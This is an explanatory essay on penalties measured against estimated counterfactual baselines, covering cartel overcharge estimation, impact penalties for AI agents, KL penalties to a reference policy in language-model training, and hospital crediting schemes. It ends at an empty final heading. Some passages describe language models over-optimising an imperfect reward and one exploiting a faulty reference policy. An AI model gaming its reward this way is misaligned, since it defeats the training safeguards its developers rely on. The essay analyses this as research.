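# Training penalties measured against an estimated counterfactual baseline, and what happens when the baseline is wrong

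## How a penalty against a counterfactual baseline works

A counterfactual baseline is the outcome or behaviour that would have occurred without the conduct that a penalty targets. Conduct that matches the baseline incurs no penalty. Courts use a baseline when they compare a cartel's prices with the prices customers would have paid if the firms had competed. Researchers in AI safety have proposed penalising a robot or program for leaving the world different from how it would have been if the machine had done nothing. Developers of language models penalise a model in training for departing from the behaviour of an earlier model that they trust more.

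Nobody can observe these baselines directly, because the cartel did exist, the robot did act, and the people whose judgement the earlier model imitates never answered most of the questions the new model will face. Someone has to estimate the baseline, and the agent then responds to that estimate, including any errors in it.

### The general form

The agent is whatever chooses the conduct, whether a firm or a computer program. It tries to make this quantity as large as possible:

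reward − λ · d(actual outcome, estimated baseline)

*Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans, 2021) uses this formula for machines that might disturb their surroundings, building on *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018). The formula also fits cartels and language models with little change.

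The counterfactual baseline is the point at which the penalty should be zero. The baseline estimator is the procedure, model or data rule that estimates this point, and the penalty depends on the baseline only through that estimate.

The deviation measure, d, turns the gap between the actual outcome and the baseline into a number, so it also determines what counts as a departure. Lindner and colleagues give the example of a chemical plant whose controller is penalized for the mass of waste it releases, compared with an idle plant. A process that emits a little poison then scores better than one that emits a lot of oxygen. This error comes from the measure rather than the baseline. Measures also differ in the direction of change they count. One that Krakovna and colleagues compare counts only losses relative to the baseline, while another also counts gains.

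The penalty weight, λ, sets how much reward the agent will give up to avoid a unit of deviation. A weight that is too low doesn't restrain the agent, and one that is too high makes it abandon its task. Designers often start high and reduce λ until the agent does something useful, but Lindner and colleagues warn that a single reduction can take the agent from doing nothing to causing harm. Adjusting λ also can't fix a bad measure of deviation. In the chemical plant example, a high weight stops production and a low one lets the poison out.

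### The competitive price

The EU's directive on antitrust damages (Official Journal of the European Union, 2014) defines the overcharge as the price actually paid minus the price that would have prevailed without the infringement, which economists call the but-for price. The directive forbids multiple damages, so the weight on the overcharge in a European claim is one. American law allows treble damages, a weight of three. In both places, the calculation of public fines starts instead from the cartel's sales, which can be measured without a counterfactual.

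Katsoulacos, Motchenkova and Ulph (2015), in *Penalizing Cartels*, argue that fines should be based on the overcharge, the amount by which a cartel's price exceeds the competitive price. A simple version of their model shows why. Suppose a product costs 1 to make, its competitive price is 1, and demand falls in a straight line from one unit at that price to zero at a price of 2. A cartel that fears no penalty charges 1.50. If the authority has a one-in-four chance of catching the cartel and fines it twice the overcharge on the competitive volume, the expected fine is half the overcharge, and the most profitable price drops to 1.25. A fixed fine may deter firms from forming a cartel, but any cartel that does form still charges 1.50, because the fine is the same at every price.

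### The inaction outcome

The other two cases come from reinforcement learning, which trains a program by trial and error. A reward is a number that scores what the program did. A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation, and training adjusts the policy to raise the expected reward.

Designers can usually write a reward for a task, such as carrying a box across a room, but they can't list everything else the agent should leave alone. A penalty for changing the world is a rough substitute for that list. It is measured against a baseline, which is an estimate of what the world would be like without the change. The inaction baseline is the state the world would be in if the agent had done nothing since the start. The stepwise inaction baseline is the state it would be in if the agent had taken all its earlier actions but done nothing in place of the latest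 one. Designers typically estimate these states by running a simulator, or a learned model of the surroundings, forward with the agent idle.

A baseline in which the machine does "nothing" needs a definition, because "nothing" can mean that nobody ever switched the machine on, or that the machine is present and always chooses a null action. Lindner and colleagues note that these can differ, since a machine's presence may affect what happens around it.

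### The reference policy

A language model also has a policy. In *Baselines and Score Centering in Policy Gradient Estimation* (Han and Hu, 2026), the situation is the prompt plus the text so far, the action is the next token (a word or part of one), and the reward comes when the response is complete.

The reward is an imperfect score, and a model optimised hard enough for it will find responses that score well but help nobody. Designers therefore want the model to stay near a trusted policy, such as that of careful human demonstrators. They can't consult the demonstrators on every prompt, so they often train a second model to imitate the demonstrators and use it as the reference policy. *Advantage Matching* (2026) describes the penalty's usual purpose as stopping the trained policy from straying too far and over-optimising the reward. The penalty measures deviation with the KL divergence,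 and its weight is usually written β instead of λ.

KL divergence measures how far one probability distribution departs from another. Take a customer-service model that can grant a refund request or pass it to a human. The reference policy grants 10 per cent of requests, and the model in training has drifted to 50 per cent. For each outcome, divide the model's probability by the reference's and take the natural logarithm. Then average the logarithms, using the model's own probabilities as weights:

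0.5 · ln(0.5/0.1) + 0.5 · ln(0.5/0.9) = 0.805 − 0.294 = 0.511 nats

The nat is the unit that goes with natural logarithms; in base 2 the same divergence is 0.737 bits. Swapping the two policies gives a different answer:

0.1 · ln(0.1/0.5) + 0.9 · ln(0.9/0.5) = −0.161 + 0.529 = 0.368 nats

Reverse KL averages over the trained model's probabilities, and forward KL averages over the reference's. According to *Future Policy Approximation for Offline Reinforcement Learning in LLM Reasoning* (2025), reverse KL penalises a model for often doing what the reference rarely does, while forward KL penalises it for rarely doing what the reference often does.

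The gap between them can be infinite. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) considers a sequence of policies that approach a target policy which never gives an invalid answer. The divergence averaged over the target's probabilities shrinks to zero, but the divergence averaged over each policy's own probabilities stays infinite, because each policy still sometimes gives an invalid answer, to which the target assigns a probability of zero.

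The direction of the KL penalty affects what the model learns to do. Suppose the reference model grants 10 per cent of refund requests, the reward is 1 for granting a refund and 0 for passing the request on, and the penalty weight β is 0.5. Without a penalty, the model would grant every request. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) derives the best policy under reverse KL, which multiplies each reference probability by the exponential of reward divided by β, then rescales the results to sum to one. This changes the odds of granting from 1 to 9 to 7.39 to 9, a probability of 45 per cent. With the same reference, reward and weight, the forward KL formula in *Toward Plasticity-Preserving KL Regularization for Capability Retention in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives 59 per cent. *EMA Policy Gradient* (2026) sets out training objectives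 of both kinds, so a complete description of a KL penalty has to include its direction.

### Three ways for the baseline to be wrong

Designers can pick the wrong counterfactual, and more data doesn't fix that mistake. Doing nothing is a safe default for a cleaning robot, but Lindner and colleagues point out that for a program driving a car on a motorway it probably means a crash. Even if a simulator predicted that crash perfectly, the penalty would favour actions that lead to it. The same mistake can occur with prices. In the model of Katsoulacos and colleagues, competition drives the price down to cost because the firms sell identical goods and undercut one another. Where products differ, the but-for price lies above cost, so an authority that used cost as its baseline would treat ordinary margins as overcharge, however accurately it had measured the cost.

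Or they can pick the right counterfactual and estimate it badly. Some error is unavoidable. The preamble to the EU directive concedes that a comparison with a hypothetical situation "can thus never be made with complete accuracy". Even an estimate that is right on average may not be good enough, as *Operationalizing Counterfactual Metrics* (Wang, Bates and colleagues, 2023) shows for hospitals. The paper studies a reward rather than a penalty, but the structure is the same. A regulator credits a hospital with its patients' outcomes minus an estimate of how those patients would have fared untreated. This causes problems when the hospital knows more about the patients than the regulator does.

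Suppose two patients look identical in the regulator's records. Without treatment, one has a 90 per cent chance of survival and the other 50 per cent. The regulator correctly estimates the average at 70 per cent and uses it as the baseline for both. Treatment would raise their chances to 95 and 70 per cent. The hospital therefore earns 25 points of credit for treating the healthier patient, who gains only 5 points, and no credit for treating the sicker one, who gains 20. If the hospital can tell them apart, it has an incentive to treat the healthier one, who benefits less. An agent that gains in this way from a mistake in the baseline that it did not cause is exploiting a baseline error.

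The agent may also cause the mistake by moving the baseline, which means acting so that the estimator returns a more favourable value. A seller who knows that next year's benchmark will come from this year's prices can raise this year's prices. An agent can move the baseline without intending to, as long as its actions affect the estimator's inputs. The stepwise inaction baseline always allows this, since it starts from a state that the agent's earlier actions helped to produce. Krakovna and colleagues explain that if an action sets a slow accident in motion, the damage is part of the baseline too by the time it occurs, so a penalty that compares only present states misses it. If the agent generates the data, collecting more of it may make the problem worse.

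One scheme can have all three faults at once, and they may look alike from the outside because in each case the penalty is low when the conduct is bad, or high when it is good.

### The other meaning of "baseline"

"Baseline" also has an older meaning in reinforcement learning, which causes confusion. Policy-gradient methods improve a policy by sampling actions and using their rewards to estimate which way to adjust the probabilities. These estimates are noisy, so programmers reduce the noise by subtracting a number, called a baseline, from the reward before using it.

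The refund example shows why subtracting a badly chosen number from the reward does little harm. Suppose the model has a 10 per cent probability of granting the request, and the reward is 1 for granting it and 0 otherwise. REINFORCE, the simplest of these methods, multiplies the reward by the rate at which the logarithm of the chosen action's probability changes as the probability of granting rises. That rate is 10 for granting and −1.11 for passing the request on, so the estimates are 10 one time in ten and 0 otherwise, with an average of 1. If 0.9 is first subtracted from the reward, every estimate is exactly 1. If 100 is subtracted instead, the estimates are −990 for granting and 111 for passing the request on, but their average is still 1.

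The subtracted number cancels out on average because probabilities sum to one, so raising one lowers the others by the same total amount. Bista (2026) proves the general result in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning* and warns that such a baseline is "not a penalty and not an extra reward". The proof assumes that the number does not depend on the sampled action. For language models, Han and Hu state the condition that the baseline must be independent of the response, given the prompt.

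Training systems often learn from responses that a slightly different version of the model produced, and they reweight each response to correct for the mismatch. Many systems cap these weights to keep them from growing too large. With capped weights, even subtracting the same constant from every reward can shift the expected direction of training, because the constant's effect no longer cancels exactly.

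The vocabulary overlaps most in work on teams of agents. Foerster, Farquhar and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Multi-Agent Policy Gradients*, introduced a "counterfactual baseline" that averages over the actions one agent could have taken while holding its teammates' actions fixed. This baseline is truly counterfactual, but its expected contribution to the gradient is zero. *Addressing Exogenous Variability in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes such baselines as widely used. Li, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization for Multi-Agent Collaboration*, apply the idea to pairs of language models in which one writes out reasoning and the other answers. They subtract the score that the answering model gets on its own, which doesn't depend on what the reasoning model wrote in that round. If that score is a poor baseline, the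 reasoning model's training signal is noisier, but its training objective is the same.

A penalty baseline offers no such protection. In the earlier example of a reverse-KL penalty with β at 0.5, the careful demonstrators might grant 10 per cent of refund requests while the reference policy, a poor imitation of them, grants 20. The best policy under the penalty would then grant 65 per cent of requests instead of 45. Longer training and larger samples would only bring the model closer to 65.

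However, if the deviation measure is plain subtraction, with no floor at zero, and the agent can't affect the baseline, an error in the baseline adds the same constant to the penalty whatever the agent does. A program in training would therefore learn the same behaviour as with a correct baseline. A cartel would likewise charge the same price, though the constant could still determine whether the firms find it worth forming the cartel.

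## How an error in the baseline changes what the agent does

When a penalty measures deviation by something other than plain subtraction, a fixed error in the baseline shifts the agent's behaviour by some or all of that error. The size of the shift depends on the shape of the measure and on the penalty weight.

A seller choosing a single price can illustrate most of this. Each unit costs 20 to make, and customers buy 100 − p units at a price of p, so the seller's profit is (p − 20)(100 − p). With no penalty, the seller maximizes profit by charging 60.

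### Quadratic penalties

Suppose a regulator charges the seller λ(p − b)², where b is the regulator's estimate of the competitive price. A small price rise changes profit at the rate 120 − 2p and the penalty at the rate 2λ(p − b). The seller does best where the two rates are equal, which gives

p = (60 + λb) / (1 + λ)

The seller charges a weighted average of the price it would like, 60, and the regulator's estimate of the competitive price, b. When λ is 3 and the true competitive price is 20, the seller charges 30 if the regulator's estimate is correct and 39 if the estimate is 32. An estimate that is 12 too high therefore raises the price by 9, which is three quarters of the error. In general, the share of the error that passes into the price is λ/(1 + λ).

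| Weight λ | Price if the estimate is 8 | Price if the estimate is 20 (correct) | Price if the estimate is 32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 34 | 40 | 46 |
| 3 | 21 | 30 | 39 |
| 9 | 13.2 | 24 | 34.8 |

A heavier weight moves the price closer to the estimate, whether or not the estimate is accurate. With the overestimate of 32, a heavier weight still helps customers, but no weight can bring the price below 32. With the underestimate of 8 and a weight of 9, the seller would charge less than the product costs to make and would do better to close.

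The share of the error that passes through also depends on how much the seller loses by moving away from its preferred price. If that loss were a tenth as large, the share would be about 97 per cent at the same weight of 3. Agents that are nearly indifferent between actions therefore follow the baseline estimate most closely, including its errors.

Unlike a fixed error, a random error that averages zero changes the seller's price only if the seller sees the estimate before setting it. If the seller must set its price first, the expected penalty is λ(p − b)² + λσ², where b is now the true baseline and σ² is the variance of the estimate. The second term is the same at every price, so the seller still charges 30, although its expected penalty is higher. If it sees the estimate first, its price follows the error, rising to 39 when the estimate is 32 and falling to 21 when it is 8.

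### One-sided penalties

Some penalties count departures from the baseline in only one direction. For example, a cartel isn't rewarded for charging less than the but-for price. The simplest such penalty is λ times the amount by which the price exceeds the estimated but-for price, or zero if the price is lower.

Take the same seller in a market where the true competitive price is 30, and suppose the regulator estimates it at 42. At a price of 30, raising the price increases the seller's profit at a rate of 60 per unit of price. If λ is 80, the penalty outweighs this gain, so the seller charges exactly the regulator's estimate, which is 30 when correct and 42 when wrong. If λ is only 30, the seller charges 45 in both cases, because its marginal profit falls to 30 at that price, and the error changes only the size of the penalty.

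Random error now changes behaviour even when the seller can't see it. A seller charging the true competitive price pays a fine whenever the estimate is too low and gets nothing back when it is too high. If the errors follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, the average fine is about 0.40λσ. With λ = 80 and σ = 5, that is 160, out of a profit of 700.

Noise in the estimate may lead the seller to cut its price to leave a safety margin, but it also weakens the penalty on small price rises. When the price equals the true baseline, a small rise adds to the fine only if the estimate is below the price, which happens half the time, so the effective weight is λ/2. The seller goes below the baseline only if λ/2 is more than its marginal profit, which is 60 here. With σ at 5, a weight of 80 is too lenient and gives a price of about 32.5, a weight of 120 gives exactly the true baseline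 of 30, and a weight of 240 is too strict and gives about 27.

*Incentives to Comply with Uncertain Legal Standards* (Calfee and Craswell, 1985) derived this result for legal rules in general. In one example, a railway's sparks may set fire to neighbouring fields, and the railway doesn't know how much care a court will require. If the court charges only for the harm above the standard, at its actual cost, uncertainty always leads the railway to take too little care, because it sometimes escapes liability. The remedy is to divide the charge by the probability of liability at the right level of care. When that probability is a half, the charge doubles, just as the weight of 120 is double the marginal profit of 60.

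The answer changes if the court charges a railway that falls short of the standard for all the harm, including the part it would have caused while complying. The penalty then jumps as soon as the railway falls below the standard, and taking a little extra care makes that less likely. Calfee and Craswell show that this can lead to too much care, in which case the penalty should be multiplied by less than one. So a designer who doubles a penalty to allow for noise should first check whether the penalty starts from zero at the baseline.

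The change in conduct may be small compared with the agent's loss. Baker and Raskolnikov argue in *Harmful Harmless and Beneficial Uncertainty in Law* that a vaguer standard may make an agent comply slightly more or slightly less, but certainly lowers its payoff. They think this helps explain why large companies will accept less favourable rules in exchange for clear ones. In the pricing example, the seller's profit after fines drops from 700 to about 565 at a weight of 80 and about 310 at a weight of 240.

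### KL penalties

Under a reverse-KL penalty, the best policy is the reference policy reweighted by the exponential of reward divided by β. So if the reference gives a rare response k times the probability it should have, the trained policy's odds of giving that response are also about k times too high.

Suppose a harmful response earns 8β more reward than any other, so that training multiplies its odds under the reference policy by e^8, or about 2,981. If the trusted policy would give this response one time in a million, and the reference policy matches it, the trained model gives the response about 0.3 per cent of the time. If the reference policy gives it one time in a thousand instead, the trained model gives it about 75 per cent of the time. A developer who drew a thousand samples from that reference policy would see the response only once on average.

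An error in the reference has the same effect as an error in the reward. *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) uses this equivalence to correct the reference, with a reward that adds probability where the reference has too little and removes it where the reference has too much. If an error by a factor of k is left uncorrected, it acts as an unintended reward of β times the logarithm of k. In the example, the thousandfold overestimate adds 6.9β, nearly as much as the response's true reward of 8β.

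Raising β makes the harmful response less likely, but it doesn't remove the factor of a thousand that comes from the wrong reference. If β doubles, the same reward is worth only 4 units of the new β, and the probability of the harmful response falls from 75 to 5.2 per cent. With a correct reference and the doubled β, it would be 0.0055 per cent. In the quadratic case, by contrast, a heavier weight passes on a larger share of the error.

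In language models, a modest error at each token can build up to a large factor over a response, because the probability of a whole response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. A reference that overestimates the probability of each of ten successive tokens by a factor of two overestimates the probability of the sequence by a factor of 1,024.

Underestimates also do damage, by keeping good responses rare. If the response in the example were a rare but correct solution, and the reference put its probability at one in a million instead of one in a thousand, the trained model would give it 0.3 per cent of the time instead of 75. *SAGE* (2026) describes this as a general weakness of reverse-KL training for reasoning, because training amplifies rewarded solutions only in proportion to their starting probability, so those the reference rarely produces stay rare. A reference probability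 of exactly zero rules an action out. *Online KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation under Misspecification* (2026) gives any policy that takes such an action an infinite penalty.

The measured divergence from the reference gives little warning of how far the trained policy is from the trusted one. In the harmful example, the trained policy is 4.6 nats from the faulty reference but 9.8 nats from the trusted policy. *RL, but Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) gives a short proof that the gap can be unlimited. In the proof, the trusted policy never takes some action, while the reference and the trained policy both take it with the same tiny probability. The trained policy then has zero divergence from the reference, and the trusted policy is also very close to the reference, but the divergence of the trained policy from the trusted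 one is infinite. Training an imitator keeps the distance between the trusted policy and the reference small, but this does not limit the trained policy's divergence from the trusted one. Cohen and colleagues also found a mild real case of a language model exploiting its reference in this way.

### A baseline that follows the agent

In all these examples the error was there before the agent acted. Now return to the quadratic penalty with λ at 3 and a true competitive price of 20, and suppose the regulator's estimate rises by 50 cents for every dollar the seller adds to its price:

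b = 20 + 0.5(p − 20)

The measured gap, p − b, is now half the true gap. Because the penalty depends on the square of the gap, it is a quarter of what it should be, and its effective weight falls from 3 to 0.75. The seller charges about 42.9 instead of 30. The regulator estimates the competitive price at 31.4 and measures an excess of 11.4, when the real excess is 22.9.

Only part of that increase comes from the seller acting on the connection. A seller that didn't know about the connection would treat each new estimate as fixed and raise its price a little whenever the estimate rose, until the price settled at 36 and the estimate at 28. The rise from 30 to 36 is feedback that occurs even if the seller isn't trying to influence the estimate. The further rise to 42.9 comes from choosing a price with its effect on the estimate in mind. Someone who saw only a high price and a high baseline couldn't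 tell which kind of seller had produced them.

If the estimated baseline rises by a share s of any price increase, the effective weight of a quadratic penalty is λ(1 − s)². Under plain subtraction the weight is λ(1 − s), so this error affects plain subtraction even though a fixed error does not. In the economist Joseph Harrington's model of manipulated prices, former cartel members have an incentive to manipulate their later prices because a court will use them to estimate the but-for price.

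### Choosing the cases where the estimate errs

Many agents have a separate baseline for each patient, customer or situation, and can choose which cases to act on. Errors that cancel out across all the cases may not cancel out across the ones the agent picks.

Wang and colleagues bound the harm in terms of regret, which is how much worse patients do on average than under the best treatment rule available to the hospital. If the regulator knows everything about the patients that the hospital knows, has an unbiased baseline and credits the hospital with the total gain, regret is zero. If the hospital knows more, regret depends on γ, the average distance between a patient's true expected outcome without treatment and the average for patients who look the same in the regulator's records. They prove that regret is at most 2γ and that in some cases it comes arbitrarily close to γ.

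In bad cases, the hospital treats exactly the wrong patients even though the baseline is correct on average. In one example, the regulator can't tell apart two equally common types of patient. Without treatment, one type has a health score of +10 and the other −10, so the baseline for both is 0. Treatment takes the first type to +1 and the second to 0. The hospital earns a point for each patient of the first type it treats, though treatment lowers that patient's score by 9. It earns nothing for treating the second type, whose score would rise by 10, so it treats only the first. Regret is 9.5, and γ is 10.

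Wang and colleagues then calculated how a hospital would treat 7,264 patients from a stroke trial, using a fitted model to supply each patient's outcome with and without the drug heparin. According to the model, heparin would help 1,360 of them. With a baseline that used all the patient records, the hospital would treat 19 per cent of patients and regret would be zero. With one average baseline for everybody, it would treat 48 per cent and regret would be 0.074 on an outcome scale from −4 to 3, enough that patients would do worse on average than if nobody had received the drug.

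A baseline that also accounted for age and sex raised regret to 0.089. Adding detail to the baseline removes some errors but can enlarge the ones the hospital can exploit. Regret did fall substantially as the regulator added more of the records, well before it had half of them. On a second dataset, of 300 horses with colic, adding age made no difference. These results come from calculating incentives, not from observing hospitals. As evidence that real hospitals select patients, the paper cites Dranove and colleagues (2003), who found that severely ill patients fared much worse after New York published surgeons' and hospitals' death rates.

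A hospital can also combine selection with moving the baseline. Say it has many patients like each of the two described earlier, whose chances of survival without treatment are 90 and 50 per cent. If the regulator estimates the baseline from the hospital's own untreated patients, the hospital can leave a few of the sicker ones untreated and treat everyone else. The baseline then drops from 70 to 50. For each healthier patient, whose chances treatment raises from 90 to 95, the hospital now earns 45 points of credit instead of 25. It would still earn 10 points for a treatment that cut such a patient's chances to 60. Wang and colleagues can also bound regret in this case, but the bound depends on the largest differences between patients who look alike, whereas the earlier one depended on how far those patients were from the average.

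A planner with no information beyond the estimates will still tend to choose options that look better in the estimates than they really are, an effect that decision theorists call the optimizer's curse. Suppose ten maintenance schedules would each take 105 crew-hours, and the limit is 100. If the estimates are unbiased, with independent normal errors and a standard deviation of 10, each schedule has a 31 per cent chance of appearing to be within the limit, and the chance that at least one appears so is more than 97 per cent. Training a program involves a similar search, since it tries many actions and keeps those with the best reward after the estimated penalty.

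Kim and Jang (2026), in *Chance-constrained selection of sequential intervention strategies from counterfactual estimates*, measured the effect by adding errors to known answers. In their setting, the limit is a fixed budget and the estimated counterfactual is what a strategy would cost. Underestimating the cost by 10 is equivalent to setting the limit 10 too high, so the arithmetic is the same as for a one-sided penalty. Their main test used a simulator of patients with sepsis and 21 treatment strategies, for which they could compute true survival and cost. Under one decision rule, they chose the best strategy whose estimated average cost was within the budget. Under a more cautious rule, they considered only strategies whose estimated chance of exceeding the budget was at most 20 per cent.

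With random errors of up to 30 per cent, the cautious rule never chose a strategy whose true average cost was over budget, but survival was 14 to 18 percentage points lower than with the best strategy that was within budget on average. With the simple rule, survival was less than 4 points lower, but 7 to 13 per cent of its choices were over budget. Underestimates were more dangerous. When Kim and Jang made every cost estimate too low on average, the cautious rule went over budget in 0.7 per cent of cases at an underestimate of 30 per cent, 9.2 per cent at 40 and 33.1 per cent at 50. The simple rule's rate reached 88.7 per cent.

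Kim and Jang tested errors in one direction because they expected models trained on past records to underestimate costs. Doctors treat sicker patients more, so a model trained on such records can confuse the effects of treatment with the condition that prompted it. In a simulation of tumour growth, one of their fitted models did underestimate costs, by an average of 14 per cent, but another, fitted to the same kind of data, overestimated them by 9 per cent. Neither error shrank as the data grew from 1,000 patient histories to 100,000. Trained predictors can therefore have lasting errors in one direction, but the direction depends on the model. With 20,000 histories, the simple rule went over budget in 10 per cent of cases with the first model and never with the second, because the second happened to overestimate costs.

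A small average error can also hide harmful errors in individual estimates. In a test that used real intensive-care records with simulated outcomes, one model underestimated costs by only 5.3 per cent on average, but its estimates for individual strategies ranged from 28 per cent too low to 79 per cent too high. The simple rule went over budget in 97 per cent of cases, and even the cautious rule did so in 12 per cent. In the sepsis simulator, the cautious rule had never gone over budget with a uniform underestimate of 10 per cent.

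## Estimating the competitive price

Customers who sue a cartel usually claim the overcharge on everything they bought:

damages = (collusive price − but-for price) × quantity bought

Invoices show the collusive price and the quantity, but someone has to estimate the but-for price. Each dollar of error in that estimate changes the claim by a dollar per unit. Spanish courts may set the amount themselves if customers prove harm but calculating it precisely is practically impossible or excessively difficult, according to the *Guide for Quantifying Harm from Competition Law Infringements* (2023) from the CNMC, Spain's competition authority.

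### Comparing prices over time

The simplest estimate is the average price in the same market when there was no cartel:

but-for price = average price in clean periods

A before-and-after comparison needs only a record of prices, and analysts may use cartel-free periods from before the cartel, after it, or both. It assumes that only the cartel changed the price. Suppose a product's competitive price is always 20 plus twice the price of its raw material. Before the cartel, the material costs 10 on average, so the product sells for 40. During the cartel, the material averages 15, so the competitive price would be 50, but the cartel charges 62. The true overcharge is 12, but the comparison gives 22 because it includes the 10 added by the higher material price.

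Analysts use regression to separate these influences. In the dummy-variable method, they pool the data from all periods and fit

price = g + f·D + k·X

where D is 1 in cartel periods and 0 otherwise, and X stands for measured influences such as material costs and demand. The coefficient f is the estimated overcharge. The method needs data on X both with and without the cartel, and it assumes that X affects prices in the same way in both. Inderst and Milde (2022), in *A Practical Review of Methods to Estimate Overcharges Using Linear Regression*, describe a case where it wouldn't: a cartel might agree to pass on more of a rise in a commodity's price than competing firms would. Suppose the cartel in the example charges 17 plus three times the material price, which again comes to 62 on average. If the two periods are equally long and the material price varies as much in each, the regression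 gives a slope of 2.5, halfway between 2 and 3. It then puts the overcharge at 9.5 instead of 12.

The forecasting method fits the relationship on clean periods alone and uses it to predict prices in the cartel period:

but-for price = a + b·X, with a and b estimated from clean periods

In the example, this method gives the correct but-for price of 50, but it needs enough clean data to estimate every coefficient. If the material price never changed in the clean periods, we couldn't estimate its effect. The method also assumes that the relationship in the clean data would have continued, even at material prices higher than any in that data.

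Inderst and Milde show that forecasting gives the same average overcharge as a dummy regression in which every influence has a separate coefficient for cartel periods, as long as each transaction involves the same quantity. The separate coefficients also show how the overcharge varied. In the example, it was 10 when the material cost 13 and 14 when it cost 17. This variation affects the interest customers can claim, which depends on when they overpaid.

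Prices often adjust slowly, so *Cartel Dating* (Boswijk, Bun and Schinkel, 2016) adds the previous period's price, with coefficient γ, to the dummy regression. The dummy's coefficient then measures only the first period's increase, and the overcharge eventually approaches that coefficient divided by 1 − γ. If the coefficient is 3 and γ is 0.75, the overcharge is 3 in the first period, 5.25 in the second and close to 12 in the long run.

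All these regressions can go wrong if the cartel changed one of the influences in X. For example, if the firms closed plants as part of their agreement, a regression that includes capacity will attribute some of the cartel's effect to the shortage of capacity and underestimate the overcharge.

### Comparing with another market

Another market can show how prices would have changed without the cartel. The difference-in-differences method subtracts its price change from the change in the cartel's market:

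overcharge = (change in cartel market's price) − (change in comparison market's price)

The method needs prices from both markets, before and during the cartel, and it assumes that without the cartel the two prices would have changed by the same amount. Gilbert's *Testing for Price-Fixing Effects* gives an example in which the price rises from $1.50 to $2.00 in the suspect market and from $1.60 to $1.70 in the other. The estimated overcharge is 40 cents. Looking only at the suspect market over time would give 50 cents, and comparing the two markets only during the cartel would give 30.

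Gilbert also calculates whether chance could explain the 40 cents, assuming 24 months of data in each of the four averages and monthly prices with a standard deviation of $1. He concludes that it couldn't, but his formula is wrong. The standard error should be about 41 cents, not 10, so a difference of 40 cents could easily be chance.

A good comparison market sells a similar product, but customers also switch to similar products when a cartel raises its price. The extra demand lets sellers outside the cartel charge more, which economists call umbrella pricing. If umbrella pricing caused half of the 10-cent rise in Gilbert's comparison market, the true overcharge was 45 cents. A more distant market reduces this problem, but its costs and demand are less likely to follow those of the cartel's market.

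The choice of comparison market also lets experts favour the side that hired them. Gilbert argues that difference-in-differences leaves less room for this than regressions with many variables to choose from, though he accepts that a dishonest expert could pick a convenient market. He suggests trusting a result only when different methods give similar answers. That helps against selective modelling, but the answers can be similar and still wrong if all the methods use the same contaminated prices.

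### Building the price from costs or a model

Analysts can also work up from the cartel members' costs:

but-for price = unit cost × (1 + normal margin)

An analyst who estimates the competitive price from costs needs the firms' accounts and an estimate of the margin the firms would have earned under competition. The analyst also has to assume that costs would have been the same without the cartel. *Margins of error*, an article by the economics consultancy Oxera, notes that cartels can weaken the incentive to cut costs. Suppose a cartel's unit cost is 40 but competition would have brought it down to 36, and the normal margin is 25 per cent of cost. The analyst estimates a competitive price of 50 when it should be 45. If the cartel charges 60, the estimated overcharge is 10 instead of 15.

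In a simulation, the analyst specifies demand, costs, the number of firms and how they compete, then solves for the equilibrium, where no firm could gain by acting differently on its own. The result depends heavily on the assumed form of competition. Take the earlier market in which customers buy 100 − p units and each unit costs 20, and suppose it has three firms with identical products. If they compete on price, the price falls to cost, which is 20. If each instead chooses how much to produce, the equilibrium price is

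(100 + 3 × 20) / (3 + 1) = 40

A cartel that charges 60 therefore has an overcharge of 40 in the first model and 20 in the second, although both models use the same data on demand and costs.

Maier-Rigaud and Sudaric (2019) observe in *The Difference-in-Differences Approach in the Estimation of Cartel Damage* that cost-based methods and simulations also rely, in a sense, on a comparison. A "normal" margin has to come from other firms or other years, and so does most evidence about how the firms would have competed.

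### When the clean periods aren't clean

An official decision may give exact dates for a cartel, but the cartel's effect on prices can start and end at other times. Authorities usually set the dates from documents such as minutes and emails, and often treat the day of a raid as the end. Long supply contracts can keep prices high after that.

Suppose the cartel that charged 62 in the earlier example kept affecting prices for a year after its official end, and material costs stayed the same. An analyst who uses the three years after the official end as the baseline would average one year at 62 and two at 50. The but-for price would be 54 and the overcharge 8 instead of 12, and customers would have no claim for the extra year. Boswijk and colleagues prove for their regression model that wrong cartel dates never make the estimated but-for price too low, at least in large samples. If the overcharge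 is measured from actual prices, estimated total damages are therefore either correct or too low.

They then looked for breaks in the price data of a European cartel in sodium chlorate, a chemical. The cartel's effects lasted long after its official end, and using the official dates understated damages by more than 25 per cent. Two of the three authors had been expert witnesses for the company that sued the cartel and supplied the data. The paper's theoretical result doesn't depend on that case.

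A price war has the opposite effect. In 2002 Germany's Federal Cartel Office uncovered a cement cartel, and it later fined the six largest companies €660 million based on their estimated gains. The office estimated those gains by comparing average prices during and after the cartel, but the cartel's collapse had started a price war. According to E.CA Economics' *How to deal with price wars in cartel damages estimations?* (2012), confidential documents described an "Operation Skunk" to eliminate the firm that had broken the agreement, and cement sold for less than its long-run average cost. Those prices made the but-for price look too low and the cartel's gains too high.

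E.CA, the consultancy a German court appointed to redo the estimate, couldn't discard the data from the price war, because few months of post-cartel data would have remained. Instead, it added separate terms to its regression for the months of falling prices, the period at the bottom and the recovery, which it assumed took twice as long as the fall. That assumption was a rule of thumb, so E.CA also tried other lengths. It estimated the overcharge at about 7 to 8 per cent, and in 2009 the court set fines of roughly €330 million. How E.CA treated the price war explains only part of the reduction, since the court also allowed for sales the cartel had lost by charging more and for problems with the data.

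Some cartels restrict capacity instead of agreeing on prices, and capacity changes slowly. Thomas Fagart and Willem Boshoff modelled this in *Capacity Collusion and Overcharge Estimation* (2026). According to CCLE, their research centre at Stellenbosch University, the cartel's effect builds up and winds down gradually, and it can permanently change the industry's long-run path. If firms have closed plants or stopped building them, prices may stay high after the agreement ends even if every firm is now competing. A baseline from those years would then be too high, and the high prices wouldn't prove that the firms were still colluding. In Fagart and Boshoff's simulations, the forecasting and dummy-variable methods were off by as much as 40 per cent.

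### An experiment on prices after a cartel

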